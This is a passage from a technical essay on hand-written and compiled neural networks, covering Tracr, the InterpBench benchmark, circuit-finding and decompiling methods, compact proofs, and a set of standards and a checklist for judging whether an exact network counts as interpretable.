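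This stretches the idea of a written network, because many of the weights depend on statistics from labelled examples, even though Claude set every weight directly and no optimiser ran. Claude was estimating an unknown rule from data, much as training does, but in far fewer and more deliberate steps. For a checksum, the weights follow from the specification, so examples could only be used to check them.

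The same difference appears in Mehta and colleagues' four language tasks. Their best network for deciding whether a film review is positive has a unit for each of 1,515 word patterns. An attention layer detects a preceding word such as "not" and reverses any positive evidence after it, and the last layer adds up the evidence. The network handles "not good" correctly, but "not bad" would still count as negative unless one of the patterns covers the phrase. Someone could perhaps prove that the network applies its 1,515 patterns exactly, but that would not mean it classifies reviews correctly. Towell and Shavlik's first network likewise followed its rules about DNA and recognised no promoters.

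On three of the four language tasks, the networks scored well above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. On the fourth, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, they scored below it. Opus had no compact rule to implement for these tasks, so it had to keep adding cases. Accuracy kept improving for about three quarters of the rounds, and the networks stayed near 190,000 parameters, roughly a thousand times the size of the networks for the algorithmic tasks.

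To predict brain activity, Mehta and colleagues had a language model write a program that computes 9,996 features of an image, such as edges and colour contrasts. They then used ordinary regression to learn how strongly each feature predicts the response in each part of the visual cortex. On a separate set of brain scans, the predictions had a correlation of 0.443 with the responses in early visual areas, compared with 0.400 for the best earlier model built from readable features. Writing the features and learning their final weights is reasonable when someone can describe what to measure but not how to combine the measurements.

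## Using written networks to test interpretability methods

A researcher who explains a trained network usually has no known mechanism to check the explanation against, because nobody wrote the network. The researcher usually tests the explanation indirectly, by changing something inside the network and seeing whether the explanation predicted the effect. With a written network, testers already know the mechanism, so they can judge whether an interpretability method's answer is right.

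*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) shows why this is useful. A circuit is the set of parts in a network that together do a particular job. Many earlier tests used a circuit that researchers had traced by hand in the language model GPT-2 small. This circuit predicts which of two people a sentence will name next. When Gupta and colleagues disturbed single parts of GPT-2, some parts outside the circuit affected the output more than some inside it. Disturbing the first feedforward layer changed the output 99.9% of the time, but the hand-traced circuit doesn't include that layer. If a method reported the layer, these tests would count it as an error, even though the finding is probably correct.

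### How the marking works

In the Tracr network that computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x", the circuit is the feedforward layer that marks each "x" and the attention head that averages the marks. To test an interpretability method, researchers give it the network and some inputs, but not the program. The method scores each connection between parts by how likely it is to belong to the circuit, and the researchers compare these scores with the true circuit.

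A common measure is edge AUROC, the chance that a method scores a random true connection higher than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5. If three of ten connections are true and a method ranks them first, second and fifth, it orders 19 of the 21 true–false pairs correctly and scores 0.90. The score can be misleadingly high when true connections are rare. With three true connections among 110, a method that ranks five false ones first and the three true ones next still scores 0.95.

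Lindner and colleagues proposed using Tracr networks to test several kinds of method, including probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect whether a layer's values contain some piece of information. The "x" program shows how a probe can mislead. A probe that detects whether a letter is an x would succeed on the input itself, because the letter's one-hot code already contains the answer. But the attention head reads `is_x`, which the network computes later.

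### The objection that written networks are too tidy

Tracr gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, and most of the weights are zero. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that Tracr networks use hard attention and often have more layers than they need. Trained networks have dense weights and seem to store many features in overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. A method might therefore pass a test on Tracr networks just by following the few non-zero weights, and then fail on a trained network.

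Lindner and colleagues accept this and describe such tests as a minimum bar. They also point out that a method may rely on properties that trained networks have and compiled ones lack. A failure on a Tracr network is therefore not conclusive either.

### Squeezing the residual stream

Lindner and colleagues made their networks less tidy by compressing the residual stream, the list of numbers held at each position. A single matrix W shortens the list whenever a layer writes, and its transpose expands it again whenever a layer reads. They trained only W, keeping all the other weights fixed, and penalised both errors in the final output and differences between each layer's output and that of the same layer in the original network.

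Lindner and colleagues compressed the "x" program's residual stream from 14 numbers to six with almost no loss of accuracy. They examined a version with eight numbers to see what the compression kept. The variables that the answer depends on mostly had their own directions. The codes for the letters a, b and c had disappeared, because the program only checks whether a letter is "x". The codes for positions shared overlapping directions.

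Codes that are never active together can overlap with little harm. Three one-hot codes normally need three dimensions, but they also fit in a plane as arrows of length 1 set 120 degrees apart. Projecting the active arrow onto itself gives 1 and projecting it onto either of the others gives −½, so the largest value identifies the active code.

After compression, the sorting program was still almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs no longer matched the original's. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 when vectors point in the same direction, stayed at about 0.8. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the variable that holds each number's place in the sorted order. The original stores it as a one-hot code, while the compressed network seems to store it as a single number.

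The compressed network no longer followed the original steps exactly, even though only W could change and the training penalised every departure. The compiler's labels were therefore no longer reliable for checking an interpretability method's answers. A method that wrongly reported a one-hot code for the place would have been scored as correct.

### Training a network to follow a known circuit

Gupta and colleagues tried to produce networks whose weights resemble those from ordinary training but whose mechanisms are still known. They trained new transformers from examples, and also trained chosen parts of each one to behave like the parts of a Tracr network. The method uses interchange interventions, in which the experimenter runs a network on one input but replaces one part's output with its output on another input.

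For the "x" program, suppose the input is "x a c x" and the replacement comes from "a x a a". The marks change from 1, 0, 0, 1 to 0, 1, 0, 0, so the Tracr network's answers change from 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 to 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4. The new transformer has to give the same answers when the same replacement is made in its matching layer.

Earlier work had trained networks this way, but parts outside the intended circuit still influenced the output. Gupta and colleagues also penalized any change in the output when they intervened on those parts. Their benchmark, InterpBench, has 86 such "semi-synthetic" networks, 85 of them based on Tracr programs. They trained the main 16 until every intervention on the validation data had the intended result.

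The semi-synthetic networks' weights look more natural than Tracr's. For the "x" program, Gupta and colleagues measured the distance between each network's weight distribution and that of an ordinarily trained network, with 0 meaning identical. The distance was 6.87 for the Tracr network and 0.16 for the semi-synthetic one. The semi-synthetic networks also responded more like ordinary ones when a circuit-finding method chose which parts to remove. Across five tasks, their accuracy had a correlation of 0.80 with that of ordinary networks, compared with 0.57 for Tracr networks.

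InterpBench also showed differences between methods that earlier tests had not shown. ACDC, which tries removing connections one at a time, did clearly better than Subnetwork Probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which parts can be switched off. EAP, which estimates the effect of every connection from gradients, did poorly. EAP-IG, a refinement that averages gradients over several points, was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

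This ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues made the networks. They found very small gradients, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect scores, and suggest that the small gradients are one reason gradient-based methods struggled. The ranking could be different on networks with ordinary gradients.

### Whether the known circuit is the whole circuit

The circuit in a Tracr network follows from how the compiler wrote the weights. InterpBench networks are trained, so the evidence for their circuits comes from tests, and the tests gave conflicting results. Interchanging a part outside the circuit, or replacing its output with its average, had almost no effect, but setting its output to zero sometimes had a large effect. In a network that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, zeroing the output of a typical part outside the circuit changed the answer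 more than half the time.

The part may never normally produce zero, so the disruption doesn't prove that it was doing hidden work. But Gupta and colleagues also replaced all the parts outside the circuit at once with their averages. The 14 networks that choose between categories kept between 63% and 100% of their accuracy. The network for the "x" program never came within 0.05 of its original output, and came within 0.25 only 84% of the time.

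Gupta and colleagues attribute these drops to the unusual internal values that such a large intervention creates. Another possible cause is that they trained the main 16 networks by intervening on one outside part at a time, which would let two such parts compensate for each other. For most of the later networks, they intervened on a random half of the outside parts together to discourage this.

InterpBench's networks have dense weights, which answers half of the objection, but each network performs one small task and has too few features to show superposition. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find circuits in these networks won't explain large language models either. That is plausible, although the small gradients are a reason for caution.

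### Explaining the parts

Finding a circuit doesn't explain what its parts do. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave language models the circuits of 84 InterpBench networks and asked them to explain all 163 parts. The researchers left out the name-predicting circuit because a model might remember the published explanation. For each part, the model examined the activations, proposed a role, and wrote code for an intervention to test the proposal. If the test refuted the proposal, the model tried again.

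Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the correct role label from five options for 79% of the parts, whereas always choosing the most common label would give 44%. Gemini 3.1 Pro described the overall task correctly for 83% of the networks. The models did worse at describing single parts in detail, with the best earning 59% of the available marks. The stronger models usually based their guesses on what they had observed, and most failures came later, from incomplete tests or code that didn't run.

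Khan and colleagues also tried the method on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Claude explained eight of the circuit's ten parts correctly, judged by other researchers' analysis. Remembering that analysis might have helped Claude, and the analysis itself could be wrong.

### Learning to find circuits from solved cases

Most circuit-finding methods start from scratch on each network. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a graph network trained on 25 networks with known circuits and tested on 16 others. The graph network uses the signals and gradients on each connection to estimate whether that connection belongs to the circuit. It can also pass messages between related connections, because the effect of changing one may depend on another.

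The graph network's median edge AUROC on the test networks was 0.946, or 0.926 without the messages. EAP-IG, which needs no solved cases, had a higher median. Learned circuit finding works on this benchmark but hasn't yet beaten the best existing method.

Tan and colleagues also found that a circuit can preserve a network's behaviour without containing the right connections. They tested two versions of Subnetwork Probing. Both produced circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour better than the graph network's circuits did, but neither was better at identifying the true connections. Researchers often have only the behavioural measure for ordinary language models, whose true circuits are unknown.

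The main obstacle was a shortage of varied examples. To avoid testing the graph network on circuits it had been trained on, Tan and colleagues removed 48 of InterpBench's 84 program-based networks, whose circuits duplicated those of eight others. That left at most 36 distinct circuits. The repetition is probably because many of the programs apply one function to each number, such as doubling or cubing it. Tan and colleagues also tried to make 30 more networks, but 21 failed to reproduce their programs' behaviour after training and one program took too long to compile.

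### Turning written weights back into programs

A decompiler goes further than a circuit finder and tries to recover the whole program. A compiler can generate as much training data for this as needed, by pairing programs with their compiled weights. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated about 533,000 random RASP programs, compiled them with Tracr, and trained a transformer to translate the weights back into code. On 1,000 new programs of the same kind, the transformer reproduced 26% exactly, and 73% of its programs were functionally equivalent to the originals. An equivalent program might, for example, use "the absolute value of x" where the original had "x if positive, otherwise 0", which gives the same result when x is a count.

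The test was easier than it sounds. About 60% of the programs in the training data behaved the same as at least one other, so many of the new programs probably computed functions that the decompiler had already been trained on. The decompiler was also about a thousand times larger than the networks it decompiled. Thurnherr and Riesen warn that trained weights are dense and unstructured, unlike Tracr's, and they did not test the decompiler on trained networks.

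### Recovering programs from trained transformers

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) started with transformers trained in the ordinary way. They first rewrote each transformer as a program in a variant of RASP, with a separate variable for every path that information can take through the layers. The translation is exact if the network's normalisation steps, which rescale the residual stream, can be replaced by fixed linear ones. The program for a four-layer network that finds the most frequent letter in a string has 16,201,616 lines.

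The method then removes every line that has little effect on the output and replaces learned matrices with simple named operations where it can. Only three lines remained for the most-frequent-letter network. They average the letters' one-hot codes to get each letter's share of the string, and the output is the letter with the largest share.

The recovered sorting program uses a different method from the Tracr program, which works out each number's position in the sorted list. Given 10, 15, 4 and 9, the trained network starts with the smallest number, 4. At each later step it attends most strongly to the smallest number above the one it has just written, and it stops when none is left.

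Huang and colleagues trained small networks on inputs of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They counted a decompilation as successful if the program made the same predictions as the network throughout at least 90% of the inputs.

| Tasks | Worked on longer inputs | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, such as sorting and copying | 8 | 8 |
| Recognising formal languages, such as balanced brackets | 14 | 9 |

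Decompilation failed on all six tasks where no network handled longer inputs. This fits an existing conjecture that transformers generalize to longer inputs when a short RASP program can do the task. It also means the method works best on networks that have learned something simple.

A program that passes the 90% threshold may disagree with the network on one input in ten, so a proof about the program would not necessarily hold for the network. Nobody wrote these networks by hand, so Huang and colleagues could compare the programs only with the networks' behaviour and with algorithms that theorists had proposed. Running the decompiler on InterpBench networks would test it against known programs. Huang and colleagues did not apply the decompiler to language models. They doubt that a short program could describe an entire language model, though it might describe how the model does a single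 task.

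## Deciding whether an exact network counts as interpretable

A proof of exactness establishes what a network outputs, but not whether anyone can understand how it computes those outputs. LM² reproduces its reference model exactly but remains unexplained, while Towell and Shavlik's first DNA network was easy to read but recognised no promoters. A claim that a hand-written network is interpretable therefore needs separate evidence, and what counts as evidence depends on what "interpretable" means in that claim.

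### Every network is already a formula

Every trained feedforward network consists of weighted sums and activation functions, so it is a closed-form expression, a formula built from a fixed, finite number of named operations. Being a closed-form expression is therefore not enough to make a hand-written network interpretable.

The formula can even be very simple. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) showed how to rewrite any ReLU network as an equivalent list of linear formulas. For a given input, each ReLU unit is either on and passes its total through, or off and returns 0. As long as the same units stay on, the network's scores are weighted sums of the inputs, and multiplying the layers' weights together gives the coefficients. The inputs that switch on the same units form a flat-sided region, and each region has its own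 linear formulas.

Chu and colleagues call a model interpretable if it expresses in closed form the features that define its decision boundary. By that definition, every ReLU network has an interpretable equivalent, so the term doesn't distinguish readable networks from unreadable ones.

The list is usually far too long to read, even for a simple rule. One step of the subtractive divisor network has two linear pieces, since |A − B| is A − B or B − A. After two steps, the first of the network's two numbers is

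- A − 2B if A is at least 2B
- 2B − A if A is between B and 2B
- 2A − B if B is between A and 2A
- B − 2A if B is at least 2A

Each further step doubles the number of pieces, because the previous step stretched every piece over the whole range of possible pairs. After 1,000 steps there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ pieces, about 10³⁰¹, but the original three units and the instruction to repeat them fit on a few lines.

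Neighbouring pieces can also have opposite explanations. The two-step formula is A − 2B for the pair (21, 10), so a larger A raises the result, but it is 2B − A for (19, 10), so a larger A lowers it. Both explanations are true, but neither shows that the network is subtracting the smaller number from the larger.

A tree is more compact than a list, because regions can share tests. In *Towards rigorous understanding of neural networks via semantics-preserving transformations* (2023), Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues run a network on symbols instead of numbers and branch wherever a ReLU unit could be on or off. The result resembles a decision tree with a linear formula at the end of each path. They call it a white-box model, although in the worst case its size grows exponentially with the network's. Subtracting one tree from another shows exactly where two small networks disagree, so a builder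 could use this method to compare a trained network with a hand-written one.

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* gives nearly exact linear versions of language models with up to 70 billion parameters. Each version is for one input and may not hold for another.

### Following the computation by hand

A stricter standard requires that a person be able to work through the whole computation in a reasonable time. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton called this simulatability. The divisor network meets this standard for the inputs 252 and 105, which take seven steps of three units each. For 999 and 1 it needs all thousand steps, but the work is repetitive and each step is easy.

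LM² does not count as interpretable because its computation is too long. Each operation is as easy as those in the divisor network, but Chawla and Dhiman count about 1.26 million whole-number operations for each character. At one operation per second, a person working day and night would need about two weeks to produce one character.

A reader can also carry out a network's steps without understanding them. Someone could work through the divisor network made of folds and get every answer right without seeing why folding preserves common divisors. Requiring simulatability is a useful way to limit a network's size, but it doesn't ensure that a reader understands why the network works.

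### A stated meaning for every part

Bates calls compiled networks interpretable by construction because every weight has a known function. This standard works best when the stated meaning is specific enough that checking the weights could prove it wrong. For example, "this unit holds the amount by which A exceeds B, or 0 if it doesn't" specifies the unit's value, whereas "this unit compares A and B" is compatible with many weights.

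The check matters because a weight can have the wrong value even when its purpose is described correctly. Every part of the first day-of-week network had a clear role, including the one constant that was wrong. A reader who trusted the description would have missed the error.

To interpret a network, a reader needs to know what its parts mean, even if its weights are simple. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) examined 21 networks that language models had written for language tasks. In these networks, 99% of the parameters are exactly zero, and 95% of the rest are small whole numbers or powers of two, which makes the networks easier to inspect. But the weights in LM²'s second and third hidden layers are unreadable, even though they are all −1, 0 or 1.

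LM² also shows why counting labelled parts can mislead. Most of its component types have a clear job. One stores the last 16 characters. Eight memory tables record which character last followed a given context, although different contexts sometimes share a slot. Another component picks the highest-scoring character through 2,016 pairwise comparisons. But the predictions depend on 6,400 hidden units that have no stated meanings and hold nearly all the trained weights.

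### Predicting what the network will do

Someone who understands a network should be able to predict its output on inputs they haven't tried. Predicting its correct answers is a poor test of this, because anyone who knows that a network computes greatest common divisors can predict 21 for 252 and 105 without knowing anything about the weights.

Errors are more informative, because the specification alone isn't enough to predict them. Someone who knows that the subtractive network subtracts 1 a thousand times and then stops can predict that it returns 4,000 when given 5,000 and 1. The prediction that the shortest-path network would first fail at the 820th point of a chain was good evidence for the same reason.

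The prediction should also take less work than running the network. LM²'s whole-number reference predicts every character the compiled copy will output, but only by doing the same calculation. This checks the copy but doesn't help anyone understand the stories.

### Rebuilding a network from 200 words

Mehta and colleagues tested understanding by checking whether a short description of a network was enough to rebuild it. Opus 5.5 described the best network for each task in at most 200 words. A fresh session then rewrote the network from only the description and the task. They ran this test twice for each task. On the 13 algorithmic tasks, every rebuilt network scored 100% on the hidden test examples. On the four language tasks, the rebuilt networks lost about 1.4 percentage points on average.

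The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because Opus had already written correct networks for all 13 algorithmic tasks without a description. The control is more informative. In it, sessions received the task but no description:

| Comparison with the original network | With a description | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, algorithmic tasks | 1.74 times as many | 2,043 times as many |
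| Correlation between predictions, language tasks | 0.74 | 0.51 |

The parameter figures are geometric means. The descriptions evidently conveyed something about the design that the task did not, but a similar size doesn't prove a similar mechanism. The subtractive network could provide a stricter test. If a rebuilt copy also returned 4,000 for 5,000 and 1, the description would have conveyed both the procedure and its limit. The correlation on language tasks is partly a test of this kind, because those networks make mistakes that a copy can share.

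The test also depends on what the reader already knows. The three words "subtractive Euclidean algorithm" are enough to describe a whole procedure to a mathematician or a language model, but someone who had never heard of it would need a longer description. The test is still valid, but anyone who reports a result should say what kind of reader they assumed.

Descriptions can also lose detail. Mehta and colleagues had an 865-line program that computes image features for predicting brain activity. Sessions given a 185-word summary rebuilt versions whose predictions correlated at 0.451 with the recorded responses, compared with 0.488 for the original. A 200-word description of LM² could explain how to train a similar story writer, but it could not specify LM²'s 5.7 million weights.

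### Explanations that shorten a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proposed judging an explanation by whether it shortens a proof about the network. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no feedforward layers, to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of sequences.

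Their explanation is that the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. On the sequence 49, 49, 50, 49, the 50 therefore gets about 53% of the weight, more than the three 49s together. The copying is less reliable for numbers below about 7, but fewer than 0.02% of sequences contain only such small numbers.

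Running a model on all 16.8 million sequences proves its exact accuracy without any explanation of how it works. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes an average. The sequence 12, 50, 7, 30 is a mixture of simpler sequences such as 12, 50, 12, 30 and 7, 50, 7, 30, so if the network is right on those, it must also be right on the mixture. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers. It assumes the worst case for anything the explanation treats as unimportant, such as the order of the numbers.

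Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation. For example, they treat the attention score as depending only on the size of the number attended to, and put a limit on everything this leaves out. Gross and colleagues compared 102 such strategies, including these:

| What the proof uses | Operations | Accuracy it proves, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it runs every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
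| Attention as an average, with order unimportant | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also, attention depends only on a number's size | 4 million | 67.5% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the remainder | 4 million | 28.4% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points weaker. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that such a proof measures both how accurate an explanation is, by how tight the bound is, and how simple it is, by how long the proof is.

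The last two rows rest on the same explanation of the network, yet the proved accuracy differs by a factor of more than two. A low bound can therefore come from a clumsy proof as well as from a bad explanation. The main obstacle to a higher bound was noise, meaning small leftover values in the weights with no recognised structure. These values hardly affect the output in practice, but a proof has to allow for all of them combining in the worst way. When Gross and colleagues simplified several weight matrices separately, these allowances grew until the bound was useless.

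A network with hand-set whole-number weights has no such noise. Six ReLU units arranged as a tournament return exactly the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, whereas each trained transformer uses 8,320 weights and still makes some mistakes. The Luhn certificate is also a compact proof, because its 145 states represent every string with no loss of accuracy.

By this standard, exactness alone does not make a network interpretable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified the 8-bit arithmetic unit by running it on every input, which would also have worked on an incomprehensible network. A certificate is evidence of understanding only if its author used knowledge of the network to make it much shorter than an exhaustive check.

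### Designed to be readable, or explained afterwards

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for using inherently interpretable models in high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes after the fact, because a separate explanation can be wrong about the model. A network with hand-set weights fits this argument well when a rule exists, since the builder knows what the parts are for before the network runs and a reader can check the weights against the builder's account.

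The opposing view is that interpretability research exists to explain networks nobody designed, and that writing a network explains only that network. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* calls the networks that language models write "programs in network form", and suggests that the language model first finds a symbolic solution and then expresses it in weights. If so, the solution was fully understood before the network existed. Bates, who defends interpretability by construction, agrees that it doesn't transfer to trained networks.

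Nobody designs the parts of a trained network, so researchers have to discover what they do. Goodfire, an interpretability company, split the 24 weight matrices of a trained language model into about 10,000 smaller components, then tried to identify each one's function. Some formed recognisable attention algorithms, such as attending to the previous token. Goodfire had no correct labels to check its interpretations against, and even if all 10,000 components had correct labels, a reader would still have to work out how they combine.

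The two camps are answering different questions. One is whether a particular network is interpretable, which depends on the network and its reader. Someone who wrote the network, documented it and can defend every part can fairly call it interpretable. The other is whether such a network helps anyone understand a trained language model, and the written network alone is no evidence that it does. A written network can still help explain trained ones, although the opposing camp claims it can explain only itself. Gromov's formula for modular addition helped explain networks he had trained, because a comparison with their weights showed that the formula closely matched the waves in them.

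Writing a rule as a network may also be the wrong way to make it readable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that for a stand-alone rule, the program itself is simpler. They recommend hand-written networks where something requires a network, such as a chip that runs only networks, a model that mixes learned and exact parts, or a test with a known answer.

### Several explanations of one network

Even the divisor block has many equivalent forms. Its three units can appear in six orders. A builder can also double a ReLU unit's input weights and halve its output weights:

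p′ = relu(2A − 2B), new A = ½p′ + q

This works for any positive factor because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Bates notes that H hidden units have H! orderings and argues that this fundamentally limits explanations of trained networks.

One explanation covers every ordering of the hidden units, so the number of orderings is less of a problem than it seems. The Luhn network's 147 hidden units have about 10²⁵⁶ possible orders, but sorting the units by bias reveals the comb in every one. Rescaling is almost as harmless, because a reader can divide each unit's weights by a common factor.

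Mixing is harder to undo. The divisor network could store the sum s = A + B and the difference d = A − B instead of A and B:

p = relu(d), q = relu(−d), r = relu(½s − ½d)

new s = p + r, new d = p + 2q − r

It computes the same divisors, and s and d still have short names. But it could equally store 0.8A + 0.3B and 0.2A − 0.9B, with the next weights adjusted to undo the mixture. Neither stored number would then have a simple meaning, even though the procedure would be the same. Training doesn't favor the version whose numbers have simple meanings, so a search for one meaning per number can fail on a network that follows a simple rule.

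Different explanations of the same network may be compatible. "It subtracts repeatedly" and "it carries out long division one subtraction at a time" are both correct descriptions of the divisor network, at different levels. Other explanations conflict only on inputs outside the network's domain. For example, one could describe the unit r = relu(B) as copying B or as returning the positive part of B. These descriptions agree on every permitted input, because B is never negative. At B = −3, the first description gives −3 and the second gives 0, which is correct.

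Conflicting accounts of how a trained network works are harder to settle. Tan and colleagues write that they know of no established way to obtain unique or provably correct circuits for real-world transformers. Several accounts can match the network well on ordinary inputs, and some of them may be false.

### Plausible accounts that are false

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, shows that a false account can be convincing. Ahmed trained small image classifiers of about 125,000 parameters and gave Claude Opus 5.5 all their weights as text. Opus had no tools, couldn't run the networks, and wasn't told the names of the dataset or its classes.

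Opus was good at local arithmetic. It inferred from the stored statistics that networks trained for only three updates had received about three. It also found that the output weights of networks trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs separate vehicles from animals, and it named the dataset with at least 90% confidence.

Ahmed then renumbered the outputs of one CIFAR-10 network, moving the vehicles to places that animals occupy in the standard order. The network was as accurate as before. Opus still correctly found the group of four outputs in the weights, but it named them from its memory of the standard order, so it read automobile and truck as deer and horse. All nine pairs of classes that it interpreted were wrong.

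The same thing happened with a network that classifies satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. Opus correctly noticed that a green feature favours output 4. The feature responds most strongly to trees, and output 4 means trees. But Opus concluded that the network classified animals and that output 4 was "frog", and it reported 70% confidence in the type of image.

Reading only part of a network caused other errors. In a network that tells cats from dogs, Opus sampled 10 of the 78 hidden units and reported that the evidence was strongest in the top row of the image and fell steadily towards the bottom. It took this as a sign of heads and ears. Over all 78 units, the evidence is strongest in the second row.

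Ahmed tested one language model, mostly with a single run per condition, and following so many weights without a calculator may be impossible for any reader, so the results don't show that language models can't read networks. Other models, given tools, translated Astra's Breakout network into programs that chose the same move in every position tested. The audit does show that a language model can give a fluent, partly correct account with high confidence and still misinterpret the network.

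A reader may learn what the parts of a hand-written network mean from its variable names and comments, without checking the weights. For example, they may assume that a variable called `is_prime` is named correctly. To test whether the reader's explanation comes from the weights, one could replace the names with neutral labels and renumber the outputs.

### Five networks compared

The table applies the five standards to four networks discussed earlier and one of the trained transformers that find the largest of four numbers. The processor is QwenPU, which runs a small trained story model as its program.

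| Network | Can a person follow it? | Does every part have a stated meaning? | Can a reader predict new behaviour? | Would a short description rebuild it? | Does the explanation shorten a proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtractive divisor block | Yes, though some runs are long | Yes | Yes, including wrong answers | Yes, for a reader who knows the algorithm | Yes; a bound on the number of steps replaces a million checks |
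| 36-parameter adder | The procedure, but hardly the 64-bit arithmetic | Yes | Yes, including ties | Probably | Yes for the procedure; the arithmetic needs its own proof |
| Processor running a story model | One instruction, but not a whole story | In the processor, but not in the story model | Only by running the program | The processor's design, but not the story model's weights | For the processor; the program needs its own proof |
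| LM² | No | Memory and selection, but not the hidden units | Only by running the reference | No | Only for the claim that the copy is faithful |
| Trained largest-of-four network | In outline | The main parts, with noise left over | Mostly | The method, but not the particular weights | Yes, with a looser bound on accuracy |

The divisor block has the best claim to be interpretable. The adder comes close because its procedure has a short explanation. Reusing constants lowers its parameter count but makes its weights harder to read.

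Whether the processor counts as interpretable depends on the program it runs. When it runs a trained story model, understanding the processor completely still doesn't explain the stories. If it ran a Sudoku solver written in C, a reader could study the source code, and the whole system would be much easier to understand.

LM² matches its reference exactly, while the trained transformer is wrong on about one sequence in 1,250. Yet people understand the transformer better, because a two-part explanation accounts for most of what it does and leads to a proof. Exactness measures how closely a network matches its specification. If the specification is itself an unexplained network, we still have to explain that network even when the match is perfect.

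### A checklist for judging a claim

1. Get the specification and the domain in writing. If the specification is another network or a program, ask every question below about that as well.
2. Find out what supports the claim of exactness: a sample of tests, a certificate for a finite domain, a proof for inputs of every size, or an error bound. Check that it covers the arithmetic the machine uses.
3. Ask who is supposed to understand the network, what they already know, and how long they would need to work through one typical input.
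4. Ask for the meaning of each part as a statement about its values, and compare some of these statements with the weights. Count how many weights belong to parts without one.
5. Choose inputs outside the domain and have someone predict the wrong answers from the explanation before running the network.
6. Give a short description to a person or model that hasn't seen the network and ask for a copy. Compare its errors and size with the original's, and repeat the exercise without the description.
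7. Compare the length of the proof with the work of running every input. If they are about the same, the proof is no evidence that anyone understands the network.
8. Remove the names, reorder the units and renumber the outputs. If the reader's account no longer matches the network, the names were probably doing the explaining.
9. For a trained network, ask which other explanations fit the same tests, and which experiment would rule them out.
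10. Write the rule as an ordinary program and compare the two. If the program is easier to read and nothing requires a network, use the program.
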